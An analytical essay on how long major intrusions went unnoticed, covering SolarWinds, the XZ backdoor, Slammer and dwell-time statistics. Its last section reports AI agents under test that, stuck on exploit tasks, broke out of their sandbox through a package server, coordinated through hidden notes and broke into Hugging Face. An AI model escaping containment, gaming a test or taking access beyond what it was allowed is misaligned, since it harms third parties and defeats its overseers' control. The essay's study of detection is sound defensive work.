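CISA's EINSTEIN system monitors traffic where the networks of civilian federal agencies connect to the Internet. Like the antivirus products that missed Flame, it relies mainly on signatures of known attacks, and none existed for SUNBURST. EINSTEIN could therefore have worked as designed without detecting the malware.

SolarWinds thinks the intruders got past the defences of private companies and the federal government by working through several servers in the United States and imitating legitimate traffic. According to FireEye, they often set up separate servers for each victim. Even if the think tank or the Justice Department had passed on the address of a control server, EINSTEIN might therefore not have found it in another agency's traffic.

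Many victims' servers looked up names ending in avsvmcloud.com, and a monitoring system that learned which addresses each server normally contacted might have flagged those lookups. An analyst would still have had to work out why a trusted, correctly signed program was looking up a strange name. The Justice Department noticed odd traffic from its Orion server but did not find the cause.

*volexity news* reports that organizations were not compromised if they prevented Orion from connecting freely to the Internet. This simple restriction worked better than detection, but it did little to expose the campaign, because a backdoor that cannot contact the attackers gives the victim hardly anything to investigate.

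Agencies also lacked the records they needed to trace past activity. Officials told GAO that some agencies kept logs for 90 or 180 days and others kept none. When FireEye published its findings, 180 days of logs went back only to 16 June 2020. SolarWinds had stopped offering the tainted updates by then, so even those logs might not have included the day an agency installed SUNBURST. Eight of the 12 agencies that described their lessons to GAO said that gaps in their logs or network monitoring kept them from responding quickly. In August 2021 the White House budget office set new requirements for federal logs, and logging set up in advance has since helped to expose other intrusions.

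### FireEye takes Orion apart

FireEye sells security products and investigates break-ins for other organizations. In late November 2020, its staff looked into an alert that a second phone had been registered to receive two-factor codes for an employee's account. The registration could have been innocent, since people often add a phone when a popular new model comes out. But the staff asked the employee, who had not registered one. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told Congress that this was how the company knew an outsider had entered its network.

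The intruders had got past the think tank's second login check by stealing a key. At FireEye they registered a phone instead, which triggered an alert, and a real employee could confirm or deny having registered it.

More than 100 FireEye employees then worked on the case almost around the clock. The company already had its own investigation software installed across its network, so they had detailed evidence of what the intruders had done and could compare it with records of thousands of earlier investigations. The intruders looked for specific information and people, and combined techniques in a way that FireEye and its partners had not seen before. FireEye therefore concluded that the intruders worked for a foreign intelligence service.

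On 8 December FireEye announced the break-in. The intruders had accessed the tools, about 300 according to Krebs on Security, that it used to test its customers' defences. FireEye released more than 500 countermeasures so that others could detect or block the tools. It still did not know how the intruders had got in.

Investigators traced the earliest signs of the compromise to a SolarWinds server. By Mandia's account, they had exhausted virtually every other lead by then, so they decompiled the whole SolarWinds platform and searched it for hidden code. They examined 4,000 executable files and millions of lines of decompiled code before they isolated the backdoor, he said in The Record's *Sen. Warner Says U.S. ‘Underestimate[s] and Underreport[s]’ on Russian Hacks*. They could justify taking apart a trusted product only because they had already done thousands of hours of forensic work.

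FireEye told SolarWinds about SUNBURST on 12 December. If the decompiling began after the announcement of 8 December, as Mandia's testimony suggests, it took at most four days. FireEye identified SUNBURST about two weeks after it recognized that an intruder was on its network. Volexity had known about an intruder at the think tank for months but had only suspected the server.

Senator Mark Warner said in January 2021 that the intrusion would still be undetected if FireEye had not exposed it. The three earlier inquiries support his view, since each led to an Orion server and ended without anyone finding the backdoor. But the attempt on Palo Alto Networks shows that the intruders were still taking risks months after the backdoored updates went out, and another victim might eventually have had the skills and persistence to examine Orion's code closely.

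On 13 December FireEye published a description of SUNBURST with signatures for detecting it, and CISA issued an emergency directive to federal agencies the same day. FireEye then worked with Microsoft and the Internet company GoDaddy to make the avsvmcloud.com address return the kind of reply that SUNBURST was programmed to respond to by shutting down for good. This disabled the backdoor on servers that could still receive the reply, but it did not remove the intruders from networks where they had already installed other tools or stolen passwords. Mandia told Congress that most victims did not know anyone had broken in until the police or a company such as FireEye or Microsoft told them.

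## What turned an odd signal into recognition?

FireEye learned it had intruders by asking an employee about a newly registered phone. Most of the other cases were similar. Someone saw a sign of the malware that could have had an innocent explanation, and recognition came when somebody checked that explanation and found it wrong.

The table adds two later cases. In 2023 spies linked to China read US government email stored in Microsoft's cloud. In 2024 an attacker hid a backdoor in XZ Utils, a data-compression package widely used on Linux systems. Each delay runs from the first activity to recognition.

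| Case | Anomaly | Who noticed it | Innocent explanation | What ruled it out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Machines filling up with processes | Staff at Berkeley and the MIT Media Lab | A runaway program | The Media Lab traced the program to incoming mail | 5 to 7 hours |
| Stuxnet (1.x versions) | Computers that kept restarting | A company in Iran | Wrong settings or clashing programs | Newly installed computers crashed too | 359 days |
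| fast16 | Possibly, simulation results that made no sense | Possibly, the engineers | A fault in a new software version | Nothing at the time; researchers later searched an archive | About 14 years |
| SolarWinds | A second phone on an employee's account | FireEye's security staff | The employee had bought a phone | They asked the employee | About 250 days |
| XZ Utils | A login service using too much processor time | Andres Freund, a programmer | An ordinary bug | He traced the time to unidentified code in XZ's library | 32 days |
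| Microsoft cloud email | Unusual access to mailboxes | State Department analysts | Normal activity, as in earlier false alarms | They investigated with Microsoft over a weekend | 31 days to the first anomaly, 35 to confirmation |

### Freund's benchmark

Something other than slow logins first caught Freund's attention in the XZ case, although the popular account says he noticed that his logins had become half a second slower. He did measure that difference later. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) reports that a failed login took 0.299 seconds with the clean library and 0.807 seconds with the backdoored one.

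Freund, posting as andresfreund (2024) in *A backdoor in xz*, explained that he was running small performance tests and wanted the machine otherwise idle. The login service was using a surprising amount of processor time on attempts that failed immediately because the user names were wrong. He ran a profiler, which shows where a program spends its time, and found that much of it went into XZ's library, in code that the profiler could not match to any named function. He then remembered an odd error from a few weeks earlier, when he had tested the Postgres database with Valgrind, a tool that finds memory errors.

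Other people had seen Valgrind errors too, and they attributed them to a bug in how xz used "ifunc", a feature that lets a program choose between versions of a function when it starts. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how someone using the name Jia Tan sent useful patches to the project from October 2021, became a maintainer, and released the first backdoored version on 24 February 2024. Valgrind errors appeared on Red Hat's Linux distributions on 4 March. An ifunc bug was a reasonable guess, because the backdoor relied on ifunc and the backdoored version also seems to have had a genuine bug in its use of the feature.

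Richard Jones (2024), a Red Hat programmer, saw the error in his own projects. He and his colleagues reported it to Jia Tan and turned ifunc off in their Fedora packages, which disabled the backdoor, although they didn't know it was there. On 8 March Jia Tan published a fix that was only a diversion, and the next day replaced the files containing the backdoor, claiming that the new ones would be easier to reproduce. The error went away. Jones thinks his team would very probably have missed the backdoor even if they had spent days inspecting the release.

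Red Hat says Freund wrote to the security team of Debian, another Linux distribution, on 27 March, 32 days after the release, though the timeline gives the date as 28 March. The delay would be 880 days if counted from Jia Tan's first patch, but the early patches appear to have been harmless.

### The State Department's alarm

The spies who read the government email had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft's mail service let in anyone with a validly signed token, a kind of digital pass. With the key and a flaw in how the service checked signatures, the intruders could make their own tokens for almost any mailbox. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that they got into mailboxes at 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

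The US State Department paid for a premium Microsoft licence that included a log of access to its mailboxes. Its analysts had worked out which applications normally opened the mailboxes and written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag any others. They saw anomalies on Thursday 15 June 2023, and the rule raised several alerts the next day. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before. The analysts rated it a moderate event, but they contacted Microsoft that Friday and kept working through the holiday weekend. By Monday they had confirmed the intrusion.

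Few if any of the other victims had bought the same logging. Buying it would not have been enough, because few organizations analysed that log in detail.

The 31-day delay counts from 15 May, when Microsoft believed the intrusion had started. The Review Board heard that it may have started earlier, because Microsoft based that date on logs it normally kept for 30 days. State's own delay was much shorter. It told the FBI that the intruders had been in its mailboxes since 13 June, two days before its analysts saw the first anomaly. Microsoft first dated the theft from the Commerce Department to 21 June, but logs later showed access on 6 June. Microsoft told Commerce on 23 June, 17 days after that access.

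### Was it luck?

After the XZ disclosure, a developer wrote on a forum that "we just got very, very lucky here". Freund largely agreed, replying that the discovery had "really required a lot of coincidences". The same could be said of Stuxnet, since a victim's local security expert happened to be a friend of Sergey Ulasen.

Malware is recognized only when it produces a signal that somebody can see and somebody pursues that signal. Freund was lucky that strangers were trying to log in while he wanted a quiet machine, but it was not luck that he tested Postgres with Valgrind, knew roughly how little work a failed login should take, and could use a profiler.

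In several cases, people noticed signs of the malware fairly often but rarely traced them to their source. Behrooz described Stuxnet's effects on a public forum 29 days after the first recorded infection. At least four organizations investigated suspicious activity involving an Orion server, but only FireEye found the backdoor. XZ produced Valgrind errors on machines other than Freund's more than three weeks before he wrote to Debian.

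The SolarWinds record suggests, very roughly, that each investigation has a one-in-four chance of finding the backdoor. If investigations were independent, the chance that at least one of four would find it would be 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68 per cent, and with ten it would be 94 per cent. On those assumptions, luck affects who finds the malware and when more than whether anyone finds it. The real chances are probably lower, because investigations are not independent. For example, the Justice Department and Palo Alto Networks both turned to SolarWinds, which could not find the cause for either.

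Luck also matters more for some kinds of signal than for others. The Morris worm's overload, Stuxnet's crashes and XZ's Valgrind errors all came from mistakes in the malware. A more careful author could have avoided them, and Jia Tan did remove the Valgrind errors within five days. But CISA re-created most of the mail thieves' method and concluded that they could not have read the mail without leaving entries in the log that State was watching. FireEye's own systems also helped produce its signal. According to *FireEye Breach Discovery* (Dube, 2021), the intruders already had the employee's user name and password, and the company's systems automatically alerted both the employee and the security team to the new phone.

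The claim that such malware is found by luck is therefore partly right. Chance strongly affected when Stuxnet and the XZ backdoor were discovered, but it mattered much less at the State Department. All of these cases were eventually solved, so the comparison leaves out programs that never produced a noticeable signal or whose signals everyone explained away, and fast16 was nearly one of them.

### What was missing where recognition failed

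People can pursue an odd signal only if they know what is normal, they have the time and authority to investigate, and the evidence survives.

The centrifuges at Natanz had always broken often. To recognize the attack, the engineers there would have needed a record of the usual failure rate and some reason to think that a change in it was not caused by the machines themselves.

Richard Basch ignored the Morris worm's error message because he was busy with a course project, and lack of time also explains much of what went wrong with SolarWinds. The Justice Department called in Mandiant and Microsoft, so Schneier (2023) is unfair to write in *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* that it "ignored" what it had detected. The department's investigators had access to the server with the backdoor on it, but they did not yet have FireEye's reasons for taking the whole product apart.

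Missing evidence mostly kept investigators from understanding an intrusion rather than from recognizing it. Microsoft turned on the better logging when Commerce learned that it was a victim, but this recorded only later activity. British victims had no such logs either, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity. Microsoft had no logs showing how the signing key was stolen. It drew up 46 hypotheses, including one involving a quantum computer, and nine months later had not confirmed any of them.

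Two failures do not fit any of the three conditions well. The Fedora packagers knew the Valgrind error was abnormal, looked into it, and had the file, but they took the problem to the maintainer, who was the attacker. Behrooz knew something was wrong and even suspected a virus, but his message did not reach anyone who could analyse one. A person who notices an anomaly also needs somebody competent and independent to take it to.

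### Which measures would have helped?

These cases most strongly support following up minor alerts. FireEye and State both started from alerts they could easily have dismissed. But several failed investigations also began with a follow-up, and they stopped when the symptom was gone, before anyone had found its cause. The Media Lab killed the worm's processes and went to dinner because everything seemed normal. Palo Alto Networks blocked the attack on its server. The Valgrind error disappeared in the next version of XZ. A useful rule would be to keep an alert open until someone can explain what produced it.

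Good evidence also supports independent checks, provided that they do not rely on anything the attacker controls. Repeating a simulation on a second computer did not expose fast16, because the second computer was infected too. The XZ backdoor made a similar check unreliable by staying inactive when it detected certain debugging tools or a setting that ordinary terminal windows normally provide. When Freund first started the login service by hand, it ran at normal speed, so an administrator who had tried only that would have concluded that the problem had gone away.

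Better checks compare two records that the attacker would have to falsify separately. Google, for example, records most of the passes it issues in a database, so a forged pass fails the check even if its signature is valid. The Review Board recommends this to all cloud companies. For XZ, the obvious comparison was between the source code in the public repository and the package Jia Tan released, because only the package contained the script that installed the backdoor. But releases normally contain extra files of that kind, so a simple comparison would have flagged harmless ones too.

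A warning needs a route that the attacker does not control and the recipient will trust. During the Morris worm outbreak, sites cut off the mail that carried the fixes. Jia Tan had prepared for warnings by arranging in 2022 to receive the XZ project's bug reports and in 2023 to receive the results of Google's automated tests. Freund at first bypassed Jia Tan by chance, writing to Debian because he thought the problem was specific to its packages. Once he saw that the XZ project itself was probably involved, he chose to report the backdoor to a private list for Linux distributors rather than to the project.

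In the Microsoft case, victims received warnings, but some took them for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought the email asking him to change his password looked strange, so he changed it without using the link. He learned that someone had broken into his account only when the FBI contacted him a month later. The FBI then arranged for officials to notify every account owner it had identified.

There is less reason to credit longer log retention with any of these discoveries. Freund relied on a live measurement, FireEye on a new alert, and the State Department on a log entry that was at most a few days old. Older logs would have been more useful for determining when each intrusion began and who else was affected. The Review Board recommends that cloud companies keep access logs for signing keys while a key is in use and for at least two years afterward. It thinks ten years may be right for some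 records.

### Can anyone afford to check every alert?

The day after Freund's disclosure, Mark W. (2024) asked readers of a Valgrind mailing list to investigate every memory error. The usual objection to such advice is that there are too many anomalies and almost all are harmless.

Suppose a company's systems record a million account events a month, such as logins and new phones, and an intruder causes ten of them. A rule flags nine of those ten, along with one in every thousand innocent events. That produces about 1,009 alerts, of which fewer than one in a hundred are real. If a full investigation takes eight hours, investigating every alert would take 8,072 hours, a month's work for about 50 full-time employees, which few companies would pay for.

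The company could first spend five minutes checking each alert, for instance by asking the employee concerned. Suppose this check rules out 95 per cent of the false alarms and doesn't dismiss any real ones. The company could also improve the rule, as the State Department did by learning which applications normally opened its mailboxes. Suppose the improved rule produces a tenth as many false alarms.

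| Method | Alerts that need full investigation | Total hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate every alert fully | 1,009 | 8,072 |
| Make a five-minute check first | 59 | 556 |
| Use the better rule, with no quick check | 109 | 872 |
| Use the better rule and the quick check | 14 | 121 |

With both changes, one person could do the work. In a month without an intruder, that person would still spend about 48 hours on false alarms.

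The result depends heavily on the assumption that the quick check never clears a real alert. FireEye's check was good because the employee knew the answer and had no connection with the intruders. The Justice Department sensibly asked SolarWinds, but SolarWinds found nothing wrong. Nine real alerts don't give the company nine separate chances if the same check fails in the same way each time. No company could decompile a product for each of the 14 alerts that remain, so the objection is right about the deepest kind of investigation, but not about a first look at each alert.

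### What happened to the federal logging rules

After SolarWinds, the US government's main attempt to preserve more evidence was a set of logging rules issued in August 2021. Agencies had two years to reach the "advanced" level. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) found that only three of the 23 agencies it examined had reached that level by the deadline. Another three had reached the basic level, and the other 17 were rated "not effective". The reasons agencies gave included a lack of staff and technical difficulties. In May 2026, all 19 of GAO's recommendations to agencies about the rules were still open.

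State was one of those agencies, although its logging had exposed the mail thieves. That discovery depended on one log that State's analysts understood very well, while the rules covered logs across a whole department.

The White House budget office withdrew the logging rules on 22 May 2026. Its director wrote in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) that the rules had improved agencies' basic capabilities, but that some requirements, such as keeping vast quantities of data with no clear use, had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (Federal News Network, 2026) adds that the logs had become expensive to keep and that agencies needed new AI tools to make sense of them.

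Under the replacement, agencies must log a common minimum and decide what else to log according to risk. They must keep logs immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. The memo is inconsistent about the six-month requirement. Its highest level with a deadline requires only three months, and six months appears only at the next level up, which has no deadline.

The deadlines run from the day CISA publishes technical guidance, which it had to produce by 20 August 2026. If CISA published it that day, agencies have until 6 July 2027 to reach the "advanced" level, more than six and a half years after FireEye found SUNBURST.

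A year of logs would have covered every installation of SUNBURST, since SolarWinds released the first tainted update less than nine months before the discovery. It would miss the first month or so of an intrusion that lasted nearly 400 days, as the BRICKSTORM cases did. Keeping logs longer would not have helped Commerce in 2023, because nobody had collected the log it needed. The news site CIO Dive reports that Microsoft agreed that July to provide its enhanced logging for free, after criticism from lawmakers.

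## How do spread and stealth set the delay, and how long is it usually?

Each infected machine gives someone another chance to notice the malware, so people should discover it sooner if it spreads quickly or causes obvious trouble on each machine. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much each factor matters and helps explain the delays that investigators have measured.

### A model of discovery

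Suppose a program starts on N₀ machines and spreads exponentially, so that after t days it is on N₀e^(rt) machines. The growth rate r is about 0.693 if the number doubles every day and 0.099 if it doubles every week. Suppose also that each infected machine leads somebody to recognize the program at a rate of h per day. If h is 0.001, each machine has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so on any given day. The stealthier the program, the lower h is.

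At any moment, the rate of recognition for the whole outbreak is h times the number of infected machines. Adding up this rate from the start to day t gives hN₀(e^(rt) − 1)/r. The chance that nobody has recognized the program by then is e raised to minus that total, and it falls to one half when the total reaches ln 2. Solving for t gives the median discovery time, and putting that time back into the growth formula gives the size of the outbreak:

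- Median discovery time = (1/r) ln(1 + r ln 2 / (hN₀))
- Machines infected by then = N₀ + r ln 2 / h

If the program does not spread, the rate of recognition stays at hN₀ and the median delay is ln 2 / (hN₀). The table assumes one infected machine at the start.

| Spread | h | Median discovery time | Machines infected by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every day | 0.001 | 8.9 days | About 480 |
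| Doubles every day | 0.0001 | 12.2 days | About 4,800 |
| Doubles every week | 0.001 | 43 days | About 70 |
| Doubles every week | 0.0001 | 66 days | About 690 |
| Does not spread | 0.001 | 693 days | 1 |
| Does not spread | 0.0001 | About 19 years | 1 |

People discover faster-spreading malware sooner, but after it has infected more machines. With h at 0.001, they discover the daily-doubling program in about a fifth of the time it takes to discover the weekly-doubling one, but by then it has infected about seven times as many machines.

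Stealth delays discovery much less when a program spreads. Making a spreading program ten times harder to notice adds only about 3.3 doubling times to the delay, because the outbreak grows tenfold in that time. For a program that stays on one machine, the same change makes the delay ten times as long. An attacker who wants to stay hidden for years should therefore limit the number of active infections first, as the SolarWinds intruders did by not using their backdoor on most of the servers that had it.

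Luck also matters more when a program does not spread. If infections double daily and h is 0.001, the program has an 80 per cent chance of being discovered between day 6 and day 11. For a program on one machine, the same range runs from 105 days to more than six years. Two equally stealthy spying programs could therefore be discovered years apart by chance alone.

### Where the assumptions fail

Real outbreaks grow exponentially only at first. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) explains that a worm that picks addresses at random wastes more and more attempts on machines that are already infected or immune. The number of infections then levels off. If nobody has recognized the worm by then, discovery will probably take longer than the model predicts, because the number of chances to notice it has stopped rising.

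Some machines are more likely to expose a program than others. A server at a security company is a much riskier place to hide than a neglected office computer, which is why fast16 avoided computers with security products. This risk can also change over time. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a copy of the BRICKSTORM backdoor that intruders installed after the victim had begun investigating them. It waited for a date months in the future before contacting its control server.

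In the model, each machine is an independent chance of discovery, but many machines run the same security software. If that software misses a program on one computer, it will probably miss it on the others. A large number of infections may therefore speed up discovery less than the model predicts, unless the program causes trouble that users can see.

Finally, the model assumes that people recognize the program instantly, but they usually need time to investigate. If someone notices the daily-doubling program at the median time, when it is on 480 machines, and takes three days to work out what it is, it will by then be on more than 3,800. A much faster worm could spread widely during even an hour's investigation.

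### Slammer was obvious within minutes

Slammer began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It attacked computers running Microsoft's SQL Server database software, or a related product, through a flaw Microsoft had already released a fix for.

Slammer fitted into one 404-byte packet and needed no reply from its target, so an infected server could send copies as fast as its Internet connection allowed. In the early phase, the average was about 4,000 a second. Code Red, a 2001 worm, had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), an earlier report by the same team, estimates that the number of machines infected with Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Code Red infections took about 37 minutes to double.

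After about three minutes, Slammer was sending more than 55 million packets a second across the Internet, and many networks had no spare capacity. The congestion slowed its growth, but within 10 minutes it had infected more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines. It infected at least 75,000 machines in total.

Like the Morris worm, Slammer revealed itself by overloading the systems it used. Its traffic cut whole sites off from the Internet and led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures. Within an hour, many network operators were blocking the port it attacked (a numbered channel for network traffic). Moore and colleagues found that even the earliest filters came long after the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine, so filtering relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread.

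The operators were also lucky, because little essential traffic used that port. If Slammer had attacked ordinary web servers, blocking their port might have done more damage than the worm.

In the model, with h at 0.001, a program that doubles every 8.5 seconds would have infected 4.9 million machines by its median discovery time, about 65 times as many as Slammer is known to have infected. If each machine were a hundred times as likely to expose it, the program would still have infected about 49,000 by its median discovery time, even with instant recognition. No plausible improvement in human attention would have stopped it. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms had to be automatic. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002), by team members Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, had predicted very fast worms on theoretical grounds the year before.

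Slammer was easy to notice partly because it never stopped sending packets. If it had spread for only 10 minutes, the team thought, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and many of the infected machines might never have been found. A more sophisticated worm could have stopped sending packets once it ran out of targets and stayed on 75,000 computers for later use. Fast spread leads to early discovery only if the program's activity stays noticeable long enough for people to investigate.

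The noise did not reveal everything either. Researchers recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, but the real total was higher. A programming error confined each copy of the worm to part of the Internet's address range, so many copies never contacted the networks that the researchers were monitoring. When the researchers published, nobody had found the first infected machine.

### What incident responders measure

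Most intrusions today do not spread from network to network by themselves. Their median dwell time rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), but dwell time varies widely by type of intrusion.

The table's figures for discovery by the victim and by outsiders come from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026), which covers the full version of the same report. The figure for attackers who announced themselves is a year older and comes from Kutscher (2025), in *M-Trends 2025*.

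| Type of intrusion | Year | Dwell time |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker told the victim | 2024 | 5 days (median) |
| Victim found it | 2025 | About 9 days (median) |
| All investigations | 2025 | 14 days (median) |
| Outsider told the victim | 2025 | 25 days (median) |
| Espionage | 2025 | 122 days (median) |
| North Korean IT workers | 2025 | 122 days (median) |
| BRICKSTORM | 2025 | 393 days (mean) |

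Most attackers who tell their victims about an intrusion are extortionists. A ransomware gang encrypts a company's files and has to reveal itself to demand payment. In 2025 attackers were the first to inform the victim in 14 per cent of Mandiant's investigations and 44 per cent of those involving ransomware. The short dwell times in these cases pull down the overall median, but they reflect how long the attackers chose to wait and are weak evidence of how well anyone can find an intruder who wants to stay hidden.

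Victims were the first to detect the intrusion in 52 per cent of cases, up from 43 per cent in 2024. They also detected intrusions sooner than outsiders did, although this does not prove that their monitoring works faster. Outsiders reported the intrusions that the victims' staff had missed, and those were probably harder to detect.

Spies depend on staying unnoticed, and so do the North Korean workers who take remote jobs under false identities. The workers have real accounts and ordinary duties, and several stayed for more than a year. Hackers whom Google's researchers suspect of links to China installed the BRICKSTORM malware on network appliances and on the servers that manage virtual machines. Yoder and colleagues note that companies often leave appliances out of their inventories, do not monitor them and do not collect their logs centrally.

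BRICKSTORM also provides a rough check on the model. The intruders typically worked through at least one infected appliance and kept two or more in reserve. If a victim had three infected appliances throughout, the model's mean delay would be 1/(3h). A mean of 393 days then implies that h was about 0.0008, close to the 0.001 used in the table. The true h is probably lower, because the average includes only intrusions that were found.

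Victims that eventually learn of an intrusion usually do so within a few weeks. If the intruder is a spy, the delay is typically about four months, and on poorly monitored equipment it can exceed a year.

### How long did new attacks stay secret?

Dwell time cannot show how long a new method of attack stays unknown to everyone. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) estimated that period for zero-day attacks between 2008 and 2011, using records from 11 million computers whose owners had agreed to share data with Symantec. From February 2008, the records listed every program file those computers downloaded, whether or not anyone suspected it at the time.

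The researchers began with publicly disclosed flaws and the malware that Symantec had linked to each one. They took a digital fingerprint of each malicious file from Symantec's antivirus detections, then searched the old download records for the earliest appearance of each fingerprint. If a file appeared before the public disclosure of the flaw it exploited, they counted it as a zero-day attack.

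"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study of data from 11 million computers, found 18 zero-day flaws, including 11 not previously known to have been exploited before disclosure. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with a median of 8 months and a mean of 312 days. (The individual dates it lists give a mean of about 360 days.) Fifteen of the 18 flaws turned up in attacks on no more than 102 of the computers, so most attackers used them sparingly. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

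Bilge and Dumitras treat their durations as lower bounds, especially for the earliest attacks. Two of the 18 attacks start in February 2008, when the records begin, so they may well be older. One of these, which used the Windows shortcut flaw that Stuxnet later exploited, is the longest in the study.

These delays are not directly comparable with Mandiant's. Each begins when a malicious file reached a computer, even if the file never ran, and ends when the flaw became public. A victim could have recognized an intruder before then without knowing how it got in. But the study followed each attack method across many victims, so it comes closer to measuring how long a new method can stay secret. Its figures are old, though, and software makers and attackers have both changed their methods since.

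### The intrusions that the averages leave out

Dwell-time averages leave out intrusions that nobody ever finds, and each annual report also leaves out those found later. These late discoveries are a particular problem when a technique is new.

Suppose attackers use a new technique to break into 100 networks in its first year. The victims find 80 intrusions after 10 days and the other 20 after three years. That year's report can include only the 80, so it shows a dwell time of 10 days. The true mean is (80 × 10 + 20 × 1,095) / 100, or 227 days.

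The true median is still 10 days, because a median does not depend on how long the slowest fifth of cases last. Readers of a report that gives only a median can therefore remain unaware of the slow intrusions, even after investigators have found them all.

Waiting three years would correct the mean if the number of intrusions stayed the same each year, but not if the technique became more popular. Suppose the number of intrusions doubles each year and the proportions of quick and slow discoveries stay the same. The fourth year's report would include 640 quick discoveries from that year and only 20 slow ones from the first year, so the mean delay would be about 43 days. As long as the technique keeps spreading this fast, the reports will make it look easier to detect than it is.

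Something similar must have happened with BRICKSTORM. In March 2025, one victim discovered an intrusion that had begun 393 days earlier, in February 2024. It was already under way when Mandiant was collecting the cases for its 2024 median of 11 days, but it could not count towards that figure because it had not been found. The rise to 14 days in 2025, which Mandiant attributes mainly to espionage and North Korean workers, may therefore partly reflect intruders who were already inside in 2024. The median can rise because defenders have become better at finding old intrusions.

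Intrusions that nobody ever finds are left out of the mean, however long researchers wait. If 10 of the 20 slow intrusions in the example were never found, the published mean would cover only the other 90 and fall from 227 days to 131, even though defenders had found fewer intrusions.

The zero-day study gives a rough idea of how many attacks people can miss. Its method found 7 of the 31 zero-day flaws that, by the authors' count, Symantec's analysts had already reported for the period. If it found the same share of the unreported flaws, its 11 new discoveries imply that there were nearly 50 unreported flaws in total. This estimate is crude because the method worked better on some types of attack than on others. For instance, it could not detect attacks on websites, and it often missed malware whose files changed from copy to copy. Still, the estimate suggests that the known cases were well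 short of the total.

### How 90-day logs shorten the figures

Expired logs also distort the averages, because an intrusion can outlast the 90 days of records that Kutscher describes as standard. In the example above, if investigators had no other evidence, they would record the 20 three-year intrusions as lasting 90 days. The mean for all 100 would then be 26 days instead of 227, even though all of them were detected.

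The BRICKSTORM investigators evidently had other evidence that let them calculate a mean delay of 393 days. In several cases the intruders had already removed the backdoor, and the investigators found it only in old backup images. Yoder and colleagues also recommend using a Windows record of connections to servers, which often goes back much further than ordinary event logs.

If a company's oldest surviving backup is from January and already contains the backdoor, the intrusion may have begun long before then. Yoder and colleagues found no surviving evidence of the first entry in many cases, so the mean of 393 days is more likely to be too short than too long.

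Because some intruders delete logs, Mandiant advises companies to copy each log to a central store immediately and to set an alert for when a machine's logs unexpectedly stop. It also recommends keeping logs for more than 90 days. A company that follows this advice may report longer dwell times, because it can see when its intruders arrived.

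## How quickly were the AI agent intrusions of 2025 and 2026 noticed?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face cut them off within about two and a half days. OpenAI took another week to find out that the agents were its own, although in late May some of its staff had seen agents reaching the Internet without permission.

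Developers announced several other agent intrusions that year, most of them months after the event. The published dates often do not show whether the developer noticed the intrusion late or noticed it early and delayed announcing it.

### From a test to a break-in

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that test whether an AI agent can write a working attack on a software flaw. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the most the models could do. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments with no direct Internet connection, and could install software only through a package server called Artifactory.

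According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and some may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to score. They found flaws in Artifactory that let them reach the Internet through it, and they also used it to leave notes for each other. Of the tasks they discussed in these notes, 93 per cent were among the 198.

Once outside, the agents took over an unprotected application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and worked from there. They found access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. They then uploaded datasets that caused Hugging Face's servers to reveal secrets and run commands. Within 13 hours of running their first command, they had administrator access to several groups of servers.

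The table combines OpenAI's dates with those in Hugging Face's technical timeline. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes that timeline.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the first breach of Hugging Face's servers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, 02:28 | Earliest action that Hugging Face recovered | 2.1 days before |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server reveals secrets to an agent | 0 |
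| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server | 11.5 hours |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action | 2.4 days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 5 days |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert | 8.3 days |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion | 9 days |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible | 10 days |
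| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes its technical timeline | 16 days |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report; METR and Redwood Research publish theirs | 46 days |

### How Hugging Face noticed

The exact time when Hugging Face noticed the intrusion is not public, but it must have been before staff cut the agents' network access on 13 July. The company therefore took at most 58 hours to notice. The campaign as a whole went unnoticed for at most four and a half days, because the agents were using the Modal customer's application by 9 July. OpenAI's timeline records no alert from that application's owner.

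Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a system in which language models sort through the company's security telemetry flagged the compromise because several signals fitted together. Co-founder Thomas Wolf told the Slush conference in Helsinki in November 2026 that the security team first saw a great many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. Their number and odd manner soon suggested that this was not an ordinary human attack.

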